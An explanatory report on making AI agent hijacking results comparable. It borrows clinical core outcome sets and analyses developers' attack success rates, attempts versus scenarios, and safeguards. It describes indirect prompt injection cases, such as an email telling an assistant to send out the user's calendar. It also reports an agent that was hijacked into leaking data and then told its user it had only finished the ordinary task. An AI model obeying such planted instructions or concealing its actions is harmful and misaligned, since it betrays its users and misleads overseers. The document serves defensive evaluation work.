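# A shared minimum outcome set for reporting how well AI agents resist hijacking

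## What agent hijacking and core outcome sets are

Agent hijacking is an attack on AI systems that act on a person's behalf. An attacker places instructions in something the system will read, such as an email or a web page, and the system carries them out as if its user had given them. Developers publish figures on how often such attacks succeed, usually in a system card, which describes a model's tests and safeguards at release. Each developer measures something different, so readers can rarely compare the figures. Clinical researchers had a similar problem when trials of the same disease measured different outcomes. They responded by creating core outcome sets, which are short, agreed lists of outcomes that every trial in a given area should report.

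### How an agent comes to be hijacked

The term "AI agent" has no settled meaning. Lassiter and Bent (2026) note in *Defining AI Agents* that even leading developers stress different properties. OpenAI emphasizes completing tasks independently for a user, while Anthropic emphasizes language models directing their own processes and tool use. Most systems called agents share a basic design. A large language model, which is a program trained to process and produce text, can use tools to search a mailbox, open web pages, run code or make payments, and it chooses which tool to use next until the task is done.

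Suppose someone asks an email assistant to summarise the morning's unread messages. The assistant calls its mail tool and gets back five messages. Four are ordinary, but the fifth comes from a stranger and contains a sentence telling the assistant to send the user's calendar to an outside address. A human secretary would recognise that sentence as part of the message and not an order from the boss, but the assistant may well send the calendar.

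Agents have this weakness because language models work directly on text and lack a formal way to tell instructions from data (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024, *AgentDojo*). The developer's standing instructions, the user's request and the five emails all reach the model as one stretch of text. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that has tested agents for this weakness, places it in an old family of computer security problems, in which a system does not clearly separate trusted commands from untrusted data (*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, 2025). In June 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reported that Ariel Fogel of the security organisation OWASP still regarded the weakness as an "unresolved problem".

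Prompt injection is an attempt to make a model act against the wishes of its user or operator by placing instructions in material it reads. The injection is direct when the attacker types the instructions into the conversation, and indirect when they arrive in a web page, email, file or tool result. CAISI uses "agent hijacking" roughly as a synonym for indirect prompt injection. For discussing success rates, it is more convenient to use the term only when the assistant takes the unintended, harmful action. The stranger's email is an indirect prompt injection whether or not the assistant acts on it.

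### What an attack success rate counts

Testers usually summarise results with the attack success rate, the share of attacks that achieve the attacker's goal. Its meaning depends on what the tester counts as one attack. CAISI's basic unit is the scenario, which pairs a legitimate user task (summarise the mail) with a malicious injection task (send out the calendar). An attempt is a single run of an attack in a scenario. Model output varies from run to run, so the same malicious email might fail nine times and work on the tenth. Testers can report the share of all attempts that succeed (a per-attempt rate) or the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeds (a per-scenario rate).

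The success rate per attempt can be much lower than the chance that at least one of several attempts succeeds. If each attempt in a scenario succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. With 25 attempts, that chance is about 22% when *p* is 1% and about 93% when *p* is 10%. Two developers could therefore test the same agent with the same attacks and truthfully publish different results, one reporting the 1% rate per attempt and the other the 22% chance of at least one success.

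CAISI ran this comparison on an agent built on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It used five injection tasks, including sending an innocuous email and downloading and running a malicious script, and tried each attack 25 times. The average success rate rose from 57% on a single attempt to 80% over repeated attempts. If every scenario had the same 57% chance of success, 25 independent attempts would have produced at least one success in practically all of them. The lower figure suggests that attacks failed nearly every time in some scenarios and succeeded almost immediately in others, a difference that can't be seen from the 57% average.

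Success can also be counted by model, which is a still coarser unit. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a public competition in which more than 400 participants made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 frontier models. At least one attack succeeded against every model, so the attackers' success rate counted by model was 100%. CAISI also found sharp differences in how many attacks worked against each model, which this figure does not reflect.

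Even with the unit and the number of attempts fixed, a rate depends on three conditions of the test:

- The attacker may replay a fixed stock of known attacks or may be adaptive, meaning a person or program that changes the attack in response to how the target behaves. When CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute developed new attacks specifically for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the success rate went from 11%, for the strongest existing attack, to 81%.
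- The surface is the setting in which the agent meets untrusted content, such as a browser, a coding tool, a desktop or a connector (a link to an outside service like a mailbox). A rate measured in a browser need not hold for a coding tool, where both the hostile material and the actions open to the agent are different.
- Safeguards are protections added around the model, as distinct from the model's own resistance. A common one is a classifier, a second program that screens incoming content for injections. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) also lists sandboxing (running the agent in a closed-off environment), giving it the fewest permissions it needs, and monitoring for odd behaviour.

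Debenedetti and colleagues found that their attacks succeeded in under 25% of cases against the best-performing agents of 2024, and that adding a separate attack detector lowered the rate to 8%. A reader who sees only the 8% figure cannot tell whether the model resisted the attacks or the detector stopped them.

### The three AgentDojo measures

Much of the research on hijacking uses AgentDojo, an open-source test framework that Debenedetti and colleagues built at ETH Zurich and the company Invariant Labs. It simulates four environments: an office suite, the messaging service Slack, a travel agency and a bank. It pairs every user task with every injection task in the same environment. The office suite has 40 user tasks and 6 injection tasks, which makes 240 pairs, and the four environments together make 629. Each pair is a "security case", equivalent to CAISI's scenario. After each run, ordinary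 code checks the state of the simulated environment to see whether, for instance, the email went out. The designers didn't use a language model as judge because a good enough injection might hijack the judge too.

Debenedetti and colleagues define three measures. *Benign utility* is the fraction of user tasks the agent solves when there is no attack. *Utility under attack* is the fraction of security cases in which the agent solves the user's task without adversarial side effects. *Targeted attack success rate* is the fraction of security cases in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal.

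Utility under attack and attack success do not add up to 100%. An email assistant that writes the summary and leaves the calendar alone counts towards utility under attack. One that sends the calendar counts towards attack success, whether or not it also writes the summary. If the stranger's message confuses the assistant and it does neither task, it counts towards neither measure, even though the attack has kept the user from getting the summary. For that reason, the AgentDojo paper sometimes reports 100% minus utility under attack as an "untargeted" success rate.

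The attack success rate alone can make a bad agent look good. An assistant that refuses every request has a perfect security score but is useless. The more capable models in the 2024 tests also tended to be easier to attack, probably because weaker models often failed to complete the attacker's task even after the injection had worked. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), a critique of the existing benchmarks, recommends that every benchmark provide all three measures so that readers can see how much usefulness is lost in exchange for security.

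Two scores from tests with the same name may also be based on different cases. CAISI fixed bugs in AgentDojo's scenarios and added new injection tasks before using it, and *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes a version with over 900 pairs, compared with 629 in the original.

### Outcomes in clinical trials

In a randomised clinical trial, researchers assign patients by chance to one treatment or another and then compare the groups' outcomes. *The COMET Handbook* (Williamson, Altman and colleagues, 2017) defines an outcome as a measurement or observation that captures the effect of a treatment, whether benefit or harm. Pain and survival at five years are both outcomes.

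A single trial seldom settles a medical question, so reviewers pool the results of several in a meta-analysis, a statistical average across studies. Pooling requires that the trials measured the same thing. If one arthritis trial reports pain and another reports the number of swollen joints, reviewers cannot average the results, however well the researchers ran each trial.

Williamson and colleagues cite a survey of 10,000 controlled trials involving people with schizophrenia, which used 2,194 different measurement scales, and a review of cancer trials in which more than 25,000 outcomes appeared only once or twice. In 102 of 143 reviews from Cochrane, an organisation that publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence, the reviewers could not obtain the findings for key outcomes from the trials they had included. Some of these gaps may come from selective outcome reporting, in which researchers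 choose which outcomes to publish, or change the main outcome, after seeing the results. Selective reporting is a separate problem from inconsistent outcomes across trials, and a field can have one without the other.

### Core outcome sets

A core outcome set addresses both faults by fixing in advance a few outcomes that every trial in a defined area should measure and report. The COMET Initiative's *About COMET* describes such sets as the minimum for all trials of a specific condition and adds that researchers remain free to explore other outcomes. Each set also specifies the condition, patients and kind of treatment it covers, so a set for adults with rheumatoid arthritis on drug treatment does not apply to trials of knee surgery.

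An early step toward core outcome sets came in the 1970s, when the World Health Organization brought together more than 30 representatives of groups running cancer trials. Their work led to a handbook of minimum requirements for data collection. Rheumatologists took the idea much further. Two of them compared European and North American trials in rheumatoid arthritis and noticed that the endpoints differed between the continents, which made the results extremely hard to combine. Their discussions led to the first conference of OMERACT (Outcome Measures in Rheumatology), in Maastricht in 1992, and the group has since produced core sets for many rheumatic conditions.

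Other specialties followed with their own efforts. The COMET Initiative (Core Outcome Measures in Effectiveness Trials) began connecting them in January 2010 with a meeting in Liverpool. More than 110 people came, including trial researchers, patients, journal editors, funders and regulators, according to COMET Initiative's *History*. COMET keeps a public database of core sets and promotes better methods for developing them. Systematic reviews had identified 227 published sets by the end of 2014, though the methods used to develop them varied widely.

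### What to measure and how to measure it

A core outcome set specifies what to measure. Developers then choose the measurement instrument, the tool or test that produces the number. In *How to select outcome measurement instruments*, Prinsen, Vohra and colleagues (2016) surveyed a panel of specialists on how to make this choice. Nearly all agreed that developers should first define the outcome and target population in detail, and 90% agreed that they should choose only one instrument for each outcome.

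Williamson and colleagues use a scheme with four parts to describe a fully specified outcome. Their example is anxiety, and a hijacking test fits the same scheme:

| Part | Anxiety trial | Hijacking test |
|---|---|---|
| Domain (what to measure) | Anxiety | Resistance to hijacking |
| Specific measurement | Hamilton Anxiety Rating Scale | AgentDojo cases under a stated attack |
| Result for each unit | Change in a patient's score by a set date | Whether any of 25 attempts in a scenario succeeds |
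| Aggregation | Share of patients whose score falls by more than half | Share of scenarios with a success |

Developers who all report "resistance to hijacking" agree only on the first row. The gap between 1% and 22% in the earlier calculation comes entirely from the last two rows, so both figures would satisfy a list that only named the outcome, which wouldn't help the reader. Requiring a fixed instrument is also risky, because security tests become outdated. *Indirect Prompt Injections* found that firewalls, filters placed between an agent and its tools, could achieve perfect security on all the publicly available benchmarks, and it describes the attacks in those benchmarks as weak and saturated. An instrument can therefore need replacing even when the outcome it measures stays on the list for years.

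AI researchers have already borrowed parts of the medical method. *2026 June "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026) reported that Evals-Consensus, an initiative on general practices for testing AI, issued its first guidance in 2026 after a public consultation and a Delphi procedure. Panel members in a Delphi rate items anonymously over several rounds and see a summary of the group's answers between rounds. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a reporting standard developed in consultation with 23 experts, covers tests of chemical and biological capabilities. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) provides a common format for AI test results of every kind. None of these sets a minimum for reporting hijacking results. The question is whether the method behind core outcome sets could produce a few figures, specified closely enough to compare, that every developer of AI agents would publish whatever else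 it chose to report.

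## What developers report about prompt injection today

By the end of May 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had each published information about prompt injection, but nobody could use it to rank the four. Anthropic gave attack success rates for four surfaces, and OpenAI gave one score for one surface. Google claimed better resistance without giving a number. Meta tested its add-on guardrails instead of a model. The technology news site VentureBeat compared the four soon after Anthropic released the system card for Claude Opus 4.8 on 28 May.

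### The spring 2026 figures

The number that drew most attention came from Anthropic's browser test, in which professional red-teamers (people who attack a system to test it) had ten tries in each of 129 web environments kept out of the model's training. They hijacked the agent in 31.5% of attempts without safeguards and 0.5% with them. In a coding environment, Shade, an adaptive attack tool from the security firm Gray Swan, succeeded on 7.03% of single attempts without safeguards and 2.09% with them. The card also covers tool use and computer use, and Anthropic ran a week-long bounty in which outsiders tried to break the model live. Anthropic also reported that Opus 4.8 did worse than its predecessor in coding.

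OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) has a much shorter section, with two sentences and a row of four scores. The test used known attacks against connectors that put hostile instructions in a tool's output. GPT-5.5 scored 0.963, where higher is better. The three earlier models scored 0.649, 0.971 and 0.998.

VentureBeat found no prompt injection figure for Google's Gemini 3. The model card lists prompt injection under mitigations, and the red-teaming in Google's separate safety framework report covers other subjects. Meta, which releases models that anyone can download, had no system card for a closed model. Its figures are for LlamaFirewall, a set of protections that developers can put around a model. Two of these protections, a classifier and an auditing program, together cut attack success on the AgentDojo benchmark from 17.6% to 1.75%. AgentDojo builds its 629 security cases from 97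 user tasks, the number VentureBeat gives as the benchmark's size.

| | Anthropic, Opus 4.8 | OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | Google, Gemini 3 | Meta, LlamaFirewall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surface | Tool use, coding, computer use, browser | Connectors | None | AgentDojo's simulated tasks |
| Main figure | Browser: 31.5% of attempts succeed, 0.5% with safeguards | 0.963, higher is better | None | 17.6% of attacks succeed, 1.75% with guardrails |
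| Attacks | Adaptive tool and human red-teamers | Known attacks | None | Public benchmark |
| Results for repeated attempts | Yes | No | No | No |

Anthropic reports the worst-looking failure rate in this table and also discloses the most. A buyer who looked only for the lowest failure rate would penalise the developer that tested hardest. The figures alone can't show whether the gaps in other developers' disclosures amount to selective reporting.

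### Which way the scale runs

A higher number is better on OpenAI's scale and worse on Anthropic's, so a reader has to convert one of them before comparing OpenAI's 0.963 with Anthropic's 31.5%. If OpenAI's score is the share of attacks that the model resisted, GPT-5.5 let through 3.7% of them and GPT-5.4 Thinking, the previous model, let through 0.2%. On that reading, attacks got through 15 to 25 times as often, depending on how OpenAI rounded, although the robustness score fell only from 0.998 to 0.963. OpenAI printed the two scores next to each other and did not comment on the drop.

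This reading is an assumption, because OpenAI doesn't define the score in the card. In *GPT 5.5*, the blogger thezvi complained about the missing definition and also argued that 99.8% was far too high for a realistic test. The second complaint has merit, because a test with scores near the maximum can detect a decline, as it did here, but can't distinguish a very good model from an excellent one.

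Later in the year, OpenAI's results for one model were published both as an attack success rate and as a robustness rate. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reported, citing an August update, that indirect attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol, then the company's flagship, 3.77% of the time. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) listed GPT-5.6 Sol for comparison at 96.23% robustness. Subtracting either figure from 100% gives the other, but arithmetic can't remove any of the other differences between developers' figures.

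### Attempts, scenarios and the range between them

Anthropic's browser table reports both a per-attempt rate and a per-scenario rate, counting each of the 129 environments as a scenario. VentureBeat's headline figure of 31.5% is a per-attempt rate. If a developer had published only that rate, readers would know only that the per-scenario rate was between 32% and 100%. Ten tries in each of the 129 environments make 1,290 attempts, of which 31.5% is about 406. Those 406 successes could all fall within 41 environments, where nearly every try worked, or be spread over all 129.

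The same calculation for the safeguarded rate is more useful to a buyer. Half a percent of 1,290 attempts is six or seven successful attacks. They may all have come from a single web environment with an unlucky layout, which would put the per-scenario rate at 0.8%. If they came from seven different environments, the rate would be 5.4%. Someone repairing the agent might need one fix in the first case and several in the second.

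The GPT-6 Astra card reports results from OpenAI's newer internal test in yet another unit, a "defender success rate averaged per defender query", which is closer to a per-attempt rate than a per-scenario one. The card does not report the chance that a persistent attacker succeeds at least once.

### Why one try does not predict two hundred

Readers can't reliably work out the attack success rate over several tries from a published one-try rate. Anthropic's own results show that the earlier formula for independent tries, 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, can be badly wrong.

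The system card for Claude Opus 4.6, released on 5 February 2026, includes a test on a graphical interface, where the agent uses windows and buttons as a person would. According to VentureBeat, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time with extended thinking on and no safeguards, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time. If the attempts had been independent, each with a 17.8% chance of success, the attacker would have had an 86% chance of succeeding within ten attempts, which is higher than the rate measured after 200.

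Running the formula backwards also gives an inaccurate result. A reader who knew only the 78.6% figure and assumed that tries were independent would infer a one-try rate of about 0.8%, less than a twentieth of the rate Anthropic measured.

The most likely reason is that scenarios differ in difficulty, as they did in CAISI's repeated attacks on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If scenario *i* has its own success chance *p*ᵢ and tries within it are independent, the success rate after *k* tries is the average of 1 − (1 − *p*ᵢ)^*k* over all scenarios. That average cannot exceed the result of putting the average *p* into the same formula, and it falls far below that result when scenarios differ a lot.

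Even two published points on the curve leave the middle open. Here are two invented sets of scenarios, both of which match Anthropic's figures for one try and for 200:

| Make-up of the scenarios | 1 try | 10 tries | 200 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| All alike, 17.8% chance per try | 17.8% | 86% | 100% |
| 21% never give way; the rest have a 23% chance per try | 17.8% | 73% | 79% |
| 17% give way every time; the rest have a 0.7% chance per try | 17.8% | 23% | 79% |

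In the second row, the attacker's success rate after ten tries is already most of what it would be after 200. In the third, the rate barely rises over the first ten tries and climbs slowly after that. A company that blocks an account after ten suspicious messages would want to know which pattern it faces, but the rates for one and 200 tries don't show which.

An attacker who adapts learns from each failure, so the tenth try may be better than the first. The success rate can then rise faster than it would if the tries were independent, so the formula no longer gives an upper limit. Developers can avoid this problem by reporting results at several fixed numbers of tries, and Anthropic publishes some of these. For Opus 4.8, it gave success rates at 1, 10 and 100 attempts on one benchmark, and at 1 and 200 attempts for coding and computer use.

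### Surface and safeguards

Opus 4.6 was also tested in a constrained coding environment, where all 200 attack attempts failed even without safeguards. The attack success rate for the same model, in the same system card, was 0% on one surface and 78.6% on another.

Willison (2026) describes an informal public challenge that provides a third result for Opus 4.6. People emailed a test agent built on the model to try to make it leak a secret, and none succeeded in 6,000 attempts. The agent had standing instructions not to reveal credentials or run commands based on an email, and the attackers had one narrow goal, so the result doesn't contradict the graphical-interface test. It does suggest that how safe Opus 4.6 is depends on how the agent is set up and what the attackers are trying to do.

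Safeguards can change which surface is easier to hijack. Without them, Opus 4.8 was easier to hijack in the browser (31.5%) than in the coding environment (7.03%). With them, coding was the weaker surface, at 2.09% against 0.5% in the browser. The two tests used different attackers, so the exact ratios mean little. Still, a security team that read only one set of rates would worry about a different surface than a team that read only the other.

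How much safeguards help also varies from test to test. On the graphical interface, they lowered the attack success rate within 200 tries against Opus 4.6 from 78.6% to 57.1%. For an earlier model, Opus 4.5, Anthropic published browser results with two generations of safeguards. Attacks succeeded 8.0% of the time against the model alone, 7.6% with the older safeguards, and 1.4% with the improved ones. A result reported "with safeguards" is therefore incomplete unless the report identifies which ones.

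The 0.5% browser rate for Opus 4.8 applies to Anthropic's own products, Claude in Chrome and Claude Cowork, which run with the full set of protections. VentureBeat points out that a company building its own agent on Anthropic's API gets the model without them. The 31.5% rate is more relevant to that company, though its own defences and tools would change it. Meta's figures, by contrast, measure how much two guardrails improve an agent on a public benchmark, so little can be inferred from them about how any particular Llama model behaves in a product.

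A less important setting is whether the model reasons at length before it acts. With safeguards on, Opus 4.8's attack success rate in the browser test was 0.5% with thinking and zero without it. That difference is only six or seven successful attacks out of 1,290, possibly all in one environment, which is too little evidence to conclude that reasoning makes the agent easier to fool. Still, if a developer tests one setting and ships another, the published rate is for a configuration its customers don't use.

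### The strength of the attack

Without safeguards, Anthropic's reported attack success rate for browser use was 8.0% for Opus 4.5 and 31.5% for Opus 4.8. The rate most likely rose because the newer test is harder. The Opus 4.5 test used an internal automated attacker with 100 attempts per environment, while the Opus 4.8 test used professional red-teamers. In the Opus 4.8 table, which uses the same method for every model, the rate was 50.7% for Sonnet 4.6, 31.5% for Opus 4.8, and 5.9% for Mythos Preview, a model that was not on general sale.

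Attackers can have very different success rates on the same scenarios. OpenAI tested GPT-Red, its automated attacker, against GPT-5.1 on an internal copy of the public attack arena that Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report on. GPT-Red found a successful attack in 84% of scenarios and human red-teamers did in 13%, and either figure could accurately be reported as the attack success rate for GPT-5.1.

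OpenAI's connector score and Anthropic's browser rate are hard to compare mainly because OpenAI replayed known attacks, which its developers could have trained against, while Anthropic's attackers were free to try new ones. Even if both companies had reported on the same surface and in the same unit, the model with the lower failure rate might still have been the weaker one. Meta's 1.75% calls for similar caution, given the earlier finding that simple filters can reach perfect security on the public benchmarks.

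### What has changed since the spring

OpenAI's disclosures have grown considerably. In the GPT-6 Astra card, published on 3 September 2026, it retired the connector test and a companion test of search and function-calling, saying that recent models had saturated them. That seems fair for connectors, since the security company NeuralTrust reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had reached a perfect 1.000 in June. But it reported a score of only 0.910 for Sol on function-calling, which left considerable room for improvement. Retiring a saturated test is sensible, but it means nobody can now say how Astra would have compared with GPT-5.5's 0.963.

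Two results replaced the old ones. On OpenAI's internal test with GPT-Red, Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect attacks, up from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Gray Swan supplied the second result, which is based on 1,810 curated attacks on coding, computer use and tool use. With 15 attempts per scenario, the estimated attack success rate was 8.5% against Astra and 27.0% against Sol.

Astra did better than Sol on both tests, but by different margins. Failures fell from 3.77% to 0.21% on the internal test, an eighteenfold improvement, but only by a factor of about three on Gray Swan's. Gray Swan's use of 15 tries instead of one does not fully explain the difference. Applying the independence formula to the card's internal rates gives Sol a 44% failure rate after 15 tries, well above Gray Swan's estimate of 27.0%, but gives Astra 3%, well below Gray Swan's 8.5%.

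Part of the explanation may be that OpenAI trains its models against an automated red-teaming agent and then tests them with GPT-Red as well, so a model could become especially good at resisting that style of attack. Gray Swan's attacks came from outside OpenAI, so the 8.5% is more informative for anyone who expects unfamiliar attackers. OpenAI also describes the Astra version in Gray Swan's test as "safeguards-enabled" but does not describe the Sol version that way, so some of the improvement might come from the safeguards.

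The cheaper models in the family did less well. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) is an update dated 7 October, when the company added the two models to ChatGPT. The Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn carried the figures in a report by 鲍, *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力*. GPT-6 Sol resisted 97.13% of indirect injections and GPT-6 Luna 95.80%, compared with 99.79% for Astra. Attacks therefore succeeded about 14 times as often against Sol as against Astra, and 20 times as often against Luna. Customers who read about "GPT-6" and choose the free version get Luna.

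GPT-6 Luna's 95.80% score means a failure rate of 4.20%, which is higher than the 2.94% that TechRepublic reported in August for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Luna. Yet in September OpenAI wrote that GPT-6 Luna improved substantially on its predecessor against prompt injection. The October figures may come from a revised model, a revised test, or both. OpenAI cautions, about its other safety benchmarks, that graders and datasets change and that scores from different cards are generally not directly comparable. So readers can't safely compare even one developer's results from two months apart on what appears to be the same test.

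OpenAI also reports scores above 99% against direct injections, which are irrelevant to hijacking. GPT-6 Luna scored 99.79% against them, which happens to match Astra's score against indirect attacks, so a summary that quotes "99.79% against prompt injection" could refer to either model.

OpenAI has already published newer results. Its addendum to the GPT-6 Astra system card, published on 26 October, covers a model called GPT-6.1 Terra and has its own section on prompt injection. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) followed on 17 November, bringing the total to four safety documents in eleven weeks. Any table that compares developers will mix models of different ages unless its compiler fixes a date for the comparison.

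### Results of zero

Several recent tests have ended with no successful attacks. Anthropic wrote in the system card for Opus 5, the successor to Opus 4.8, that the largest gains in agent safety had come in resistance to prompt injection, across coding, computer use and browser use. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported that browser attacks succeeded in none of 129 test scenarios. Opus 4.8 had also reached zero across 129 environments, with safeguards on and thinking off. The size of the improvement depends on whether Opus 5 was tested with safeguards. Without them, the success rate would have fallen by 31.5 percentage points, but with them it would have fallen by 0.5 points at most.

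A measured attack success rate of zero also has a margin of error. If no attacks succeed in *n* independent trials, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* at 95% confidence. Attempts within one environment tend to succeed or fail together, so it is safer to set *n* to the 129 environments than to the total number of attempts. The upper limit is then about 2.3% of environments. This also assumes that the 129 environments resemble those the agent will meet in use, but attackers have an incentive to look for pages that differ.

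OpenAI ran a larger test on dots, its always-on agents built on GPT-6 Astra, which read a user's incoming email and act on it. In each of 100 runs, a dot received 500 simulated emails, including 166 attacks written by a version of GPT-Red. None of the 16,600 attacks succeeded. In a second experiment, the attacker refined a single email in response to the dot's behavior, and all 2,638 valid attempts failed. These attempts came in 100 chains, with each email building on the last, so a cautious upper limit on the attacker's success rate is about 3% of chains.

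That is a demanding test by the standards of the spring, because the attacker adapted and OpenAI gave it the agent's confirmation policy and the descriptions of its tools. Human red-teamers also tested dots and found weaknesses in how the agents handled sensitive disclosures and asked for confirmation. OpenAI changed its policies in response. It says it is still addressing "known vulnerabilities", which typically need a lot of setup along with either very permissive instructions or advanced techniques. OpenAI published no success rate for the human testers, so a table of figures would show two zeros for dots and omit the problems those testers found.

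### The closest pair of figures

Rival developers' models now have one pair of results that look comparable. On Gray Swan's test of indirect prompt injection, the attack success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0% against Anthropic's Opus 5, according to The Decoder, and 8.5% against OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to OpenAI. The developers' previous models had rates of 5.5% and 27.0%, respectively. Lower is better in both results, and both used the same number of attempts and attacks supplied by the same company. On this evidence, Opus 5 was probably harder to hijack than GPT-6 Astra in mid-2026, a conclusion that the connector score and the browser rate could not support.

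The comparison between the two developers' results supports only a probable conclusion. OpenAI's figure comes from attacks that Gray Swan gathered in its early 2026 competitions. A fair comparison would need the same 1,810 attacks in both tests, matching safeguards and reasoning settings, and disclosure of whether either developer had trained on attacks from those competitions. Developers could report each of these details in a line or two.

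## Three proposals for making the results comparable

One proposal is to agree on a few extra details that every developer must report beside each figure, which would have removed much of the doubt about Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra. Another is to have an outside body attack every model in the same way, so that developers would not have to report these details. Some researchers distrust both ideas. They argue that a success rate depends on the attacker as much as the agent, and they would rather see developers publish a reasoned argument with its weak points marked. No author holds any of these positions in full, and several would accept parts of more than one.

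### A minimum list

Supporters of a minimum list can use arguments from medicine. In *Developing core outcome sets for clinical trials*, Williamson, Altman and colleagues (2012) argue that a core set makes trials easier to compare, makes selective reporting harder, and directs researchers to outcomes that matter to patients and others who make decisions about care.

In medicine, easier comparison means that reviewers leave fewer trials out of a meta-analysis. Nobody needs to pool hijacking results, but a buyer comparing two figures needs them to measure the same thing. At present, even rates with the same name can measure different things. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) found one "success rate" that counts malicious records entering an agent's memory, whether or not the agent acts on them. Another counts a success if any of several reworded prompts works. According to the survey, researchers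 could remove most of this ambiguity by stating the denominator and the success condition for every rate.

The argument about selective reporting is that a developer that chooses what to publish can leave out a bad result without anyone noticing, but a fixed list would make the gap visible. Williamson and colleagues add that researchers who don't use a core set should explain why in the trial's protocol and again in its report. Google currently has no obligation to explain the missing Gemini 3 figure.

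Patients have sometimes named relevant outcomes that practitioners might not have considered on their own. Here, the nearest equivalent to the patient is the person whose mailbox the agent reads, who would presumably want to know whether a hijacked agent tells its user afterwards. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026) describes this as an outcome the field does not report. In the one attack that succeeded in its own tests of frontier models, the agent sent the data out and then reported only that it had finished the ordinary task. One case is little evidence of how often this happens.

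Several recent papers propose minimum standards. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, propose a "minimum reporting standard" of six items, ranging from the exact model version to archived records of what the agent did. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026) lists what a test of robots and similar systems should report "at least". The two lists only partly overlap, so a developer that wanted to comply would have to choose between them, which a consensus process is supposed to prevent.

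These proposals also differ from a core outcome set, which specifies the results researchers should produce. Medicine has separate guidelines for what researchers should disclose about their methods. *Frontier Lag* (2026), which offers a checklist called VERSIO-AI for academic tests of AI models, surveys the medical guidelines for describing studies that involve AI, including CONSORT-AI for clinical trials of AI treatments. Much of what Zhu and Cai ask for is disclosure. But if a developer disclosed everything about a test that no other developer runs, readers still couldn't compare the result with anyone else's.

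Even if a list specified the results to report, two developers could fill in the same line under the same conditions while one used much better attackers than the other. GPT-Red, for example, was a much better attacker than the human red-teamers.

### A shared test

If one body attacked every model under one protocol, every model would face the same attackers and the results would share a format, so nobody would need to negotiate a list of outcomes to report. In the fullest version of this proposal, a developer would give the tester access to a new model at least a week before release, and the tester would commit to publishing the results at launch. A developer that thought the standard set-up unfair to its model could ask for a second run with its own tools, and the tester would publish both figures.

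Advocates of outside testing often cite car safety. Euro NCAP has crash-tested new cars to a common protocol since 1997, and carmakers take part voluntarily because good ratings sell cars. Manufacturers criticized the first tests as too severe for any car to earn the top rating, but a Volvo earned it five months later. Euro NCAP has since changed its tests repeatedly and warns readers not to compare ratings from different periods.

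Their other favourite precedent, company accounts, fits the proposal less well, because an auditor checks a company's own figure while a crash tester produces a new one. American companies write their accounts under common rules that grew out of the Great Depression. Outside auditors check the accounts, and since 2002 a public board has overseen the auditors. The accounting rules serve much the same purpose as a minimum list, because they specify what every company must report and how.

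*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes giving auditors deep access to non-public information so they can carry out "rigorous third-party verification" of developers' safety and security claims. It also argues that auditing works only if there are meaningful standards to audit against. An AI auditor would therefore need something like a list, and only a tester on the Euro NCAP model could work without one.

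Part of a shared test already exists. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes a passage from the Opus 5 system card in which Anthropic compares its own and rival models on Gray Swan's benchmark:

| Model | Attacker succeeds within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
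| Muse Spark | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% |

This comparison is much closer to what a buyer wants than anything available in the spring. But the company that published it also made its top four models, and one of its figures conflicts with another source. OpenAI ran what looks like the same test, with Gray Swan's attacks and 15 attempts, and reported a rate of 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, seven percentage points worse than the comparison's figure. Favouritism is unlikely to explain the gap, since the worse figure comes from Sol's own developer. The two companies probably used different selections of attacks or different settings, and a single tester would have had to pick one set of each.

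### The 2026 competition

Gray Swan hosted the best-documented shared test, the competition behind CAISI's finding that every model could be hijacked. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people competing for $40,000 in prizes made 271,588 attempts to hijack 13 models over three weeks, and that 8,648 attempts succeeded. Anthropic proposed the competition, and the UK AI Security Institute and AI developers sponsored it. The institute and CAISI commented on the scoring design.

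In each scenario, the attacker could write in one place, such as the body of a marketing email. The attacker could read the whole conversation up to that point and knew which action to trigger. In one scenario, the attacker had to make an email assistant mark a message about a critical contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and its final reply gave no sign of it. The website hid the models' names so that participants could not target a particular company.

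Success rates per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attackers broke Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios (35%) and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. Overall, 3.2% of attempts succeeded, but participants asked for a verdict on only 67,634 attempts. The success rate would be 12.8% if only those were counted.

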